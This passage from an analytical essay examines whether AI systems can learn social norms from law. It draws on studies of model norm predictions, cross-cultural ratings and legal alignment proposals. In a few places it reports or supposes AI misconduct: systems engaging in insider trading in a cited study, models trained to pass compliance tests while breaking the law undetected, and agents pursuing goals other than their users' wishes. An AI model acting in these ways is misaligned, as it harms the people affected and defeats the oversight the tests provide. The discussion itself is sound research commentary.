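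The models also made some large errors. GPT-4.5 estimated a rating of 2.73 for reading in church, but people's average rating was 6.43. The researchers suggest that people were thinking of hymns and prayers, while the model treated reading as a private distraction. Different models tended to err in the same direction (their errors had correlations of 0.29 to 0.60), so asking several models would correct only some of the mistakes.

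Norms vary between countries, and models are much worse at predicting this variation. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, tested GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro against ratings of 150 scenarios from more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. The differences the models estimated between societies were on average 43% to 49% as large as the real ones.

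The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given scenario. The average correlation between their estimates and the survey was only 0.23 to 0.33. For example, participants in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same Arabic questionnaire differently, but no model reproduced these differences in either English or Arabic. When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States.

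These results give some support to the idea of learning from law. The models did best on kissing and flirting, and Eriksson and colleagues suggest this may be because people write more openly about cultural differences in such behaviour. If so, statutes and judgments could help, since they state what each country requires. But they could help only with conduct that some law covers, and the models did poorly on talking and reading a newspaper, which laws seldom mention.

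### Where law and social norms differ

Negligence is one of the areas where law is closest to everyday judgment, but the two differ even there. Learned Hand's formula depends on what a precaution costs, while Jaeger's mock jurors, and the models in Arbel's repeat of the experiment, gave more weight to what others do. If no shop in Nashville used a cheap mat that would prevent most falls, a model that had learned Hand's approach would probably call the shops negligent, while one that had learned from ordinary people would be more likely to excuse them.

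Published opinions are also an incomplete record of what counts as reasonable. Juries decide many negligence cases, but they usually give no reasons. Judges write the opinions, and they often decide only whether a jury could find the defendant careless. The court in *Clark*, for example, allowed a jury to find against the shop but didn't require it to. A model trained on such opinions would learn the limits within which juries may decide, but not what most people would consider careless within those limits.

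The law also permits much that people condemn. In most American states, a passer-by has no legal duty to pull a drowning stranger from a pond, even when the rescue would be easy. Legislatures leave conduct legal for many reasons, including privacy, free speech and the difficulty of enforcement, so a model can't infer approval from the absence of a law. Kolt and colleagues accept that law covers only a small part of a community's values. Nay adds that law mostly sets out what people should avoid, which makes it a poor guide to what an AI system should try to achieve.

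In other cases, people accept conduct that the law forbids. Kolt and colleagues point out that legislators write most laws expecting only partial enforcement. A self-driving car that never exceeded the speed limit, even in a medical emergency, would obey the law, but few people would want it to drive that way.

People often let breaches of social norms pass too. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) compares people's and models' predictions of how others would respond to a violation. People preferred restraint, while the models leaned towards action. The openly available models also overestimated how wrong the violations were. A model could therefore identify a norm correctly and still be wrong about how strictly people want it enforced.

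Nay's best argument for law over ethics is that legislatures and courts keep the law up to date. They update only the law in force, and a model's training data also contains the law of the past. American courts once enforced slavery and racial segregation, and their opinions are still in the published reports. Models have had trouble with much simpler changes in the law. On PLawBench, several models cited articles of Chinese law that had been repealed or replaced.

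Current law can also favour people with power. Kolt and colleagues write that an aligned system must refuse to carry out laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They are less sure about a tax that falls mainly on a minority too weak to change it. They mention relying on international human rights law as one response. Letting a system choose which laws to obey would be risky, because the law would no longer apply equally to everyone.

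Nay admits that law reflects political power and is an imperfect summary of what citizens want. He proposes giving more weight to the laws that best express people's views, including the views of groups that lawmakers have historically ignored. But researchers would need an independent measure of those views to set the weights. Surveys are the obvious choice, though Nay prefers law to surveys partly because he thinks surveys lack authority.

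### Knowing a norm and acting on it

In most legal tests, a model judges who should win a dispute or whether someone else behaved properly. An AI agent that books travel or trades shares has its own task, and breaking a rule may help it succeed. A tax adviser can use the same knowledge of the law to file an honest return or to find a loophole. Nay says his article is mainly about specifying what people want, and he treats the risk that a system will pursue other goals as a separate problem. Legal test scores provide evidence about how well people's wishes can be specified, but very little about whether a system will pursue other goals.

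There is little direct evidence on how models behave when the law applies to their own actions. Kolt and colleagues report that existing tests mostly measure how well models do legal work, and seldom whether agents obey the law while doing something else. The exceptions tend to cover narrow areas, such as the EU's data protection law and its AI Act. Kolt and colleagues also cite work by Scheurer and colleagues (2024) in which AI systems engaged in insider trading. This shows that violations can happen, but not how often they do or whether better legal knowledge would make them rarer.

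Researchers could measure the gap between knowing the law and following it by testing the same model twice. They would ask it in one session whether a particular advertisement is fraudulent, and in another to write an advertisement for a weak product. If the model called a claim fraudulent in the first session and made the same kind of claim in the second, ignorance of the law would not explain the violation. The test would have to use many products and hide its purpose, because developers could otherwise train a model to pass it. Kolt and colleagues warn that optimizing for compliance tests could produce systems that break the law in ways the tests don't detect.

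### How far the proponents' replies go

Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment a "lower bound" that other methods can build on, and do not claim that law is enough. This answers the objection that law leaves out most social norms, and it fits the evidence better than Nay's view that law should be the core framework and ethics a secondary one. However, a lower bound should be something every system ought to meet, and Kolt and colleagues agree that some laws are unjust and some violations justified. Someone has to decide on the exceptions, because the law alone can't always supply them.

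Their argument about legitimacy is stronger. AI companies currently write most of the principles that guide their models, with little public involvement. Anthropic's original list of principles for its Claude models, for example, drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. In a democracy, people can help shape the law by voting for legislators, commenting on proposed regulations and serving on juries. The outcome can bind even those who disagree with it, so someone who voted against a tax still has to pay it.

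This is a good reason for AI systems to obey democratic law, but it doesn't show that they can learn social norms from it. If the law's authority is the reason to follow it, a model should follow negligence law even where most people disagree with it, and the model's agreement with lay opinion doesn't matter. The reply is also weaker in countries without democratic institutions. Even in democracies, it would be weaker if AI systems came to write or interpret much of the law meant to guide them, a danger Kolt and colleagues raise themselves.

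They also argue that a system has to understand the law before it can uphold it. This isn't true of every rule, since a mechanical limiter can keep a car below 45 miles per hour without knowledge of traffic law. The claim is much more plausible for standards, because no device can block every misleading advertisement in advance. Poor results on legal tests are therefore more informative than good ones. If a model's answer about whether an advertisement is misleading depends on the order of the options, the model can't reliably avoid writing misleading advertisements, but one that always answers correctly might still write them.
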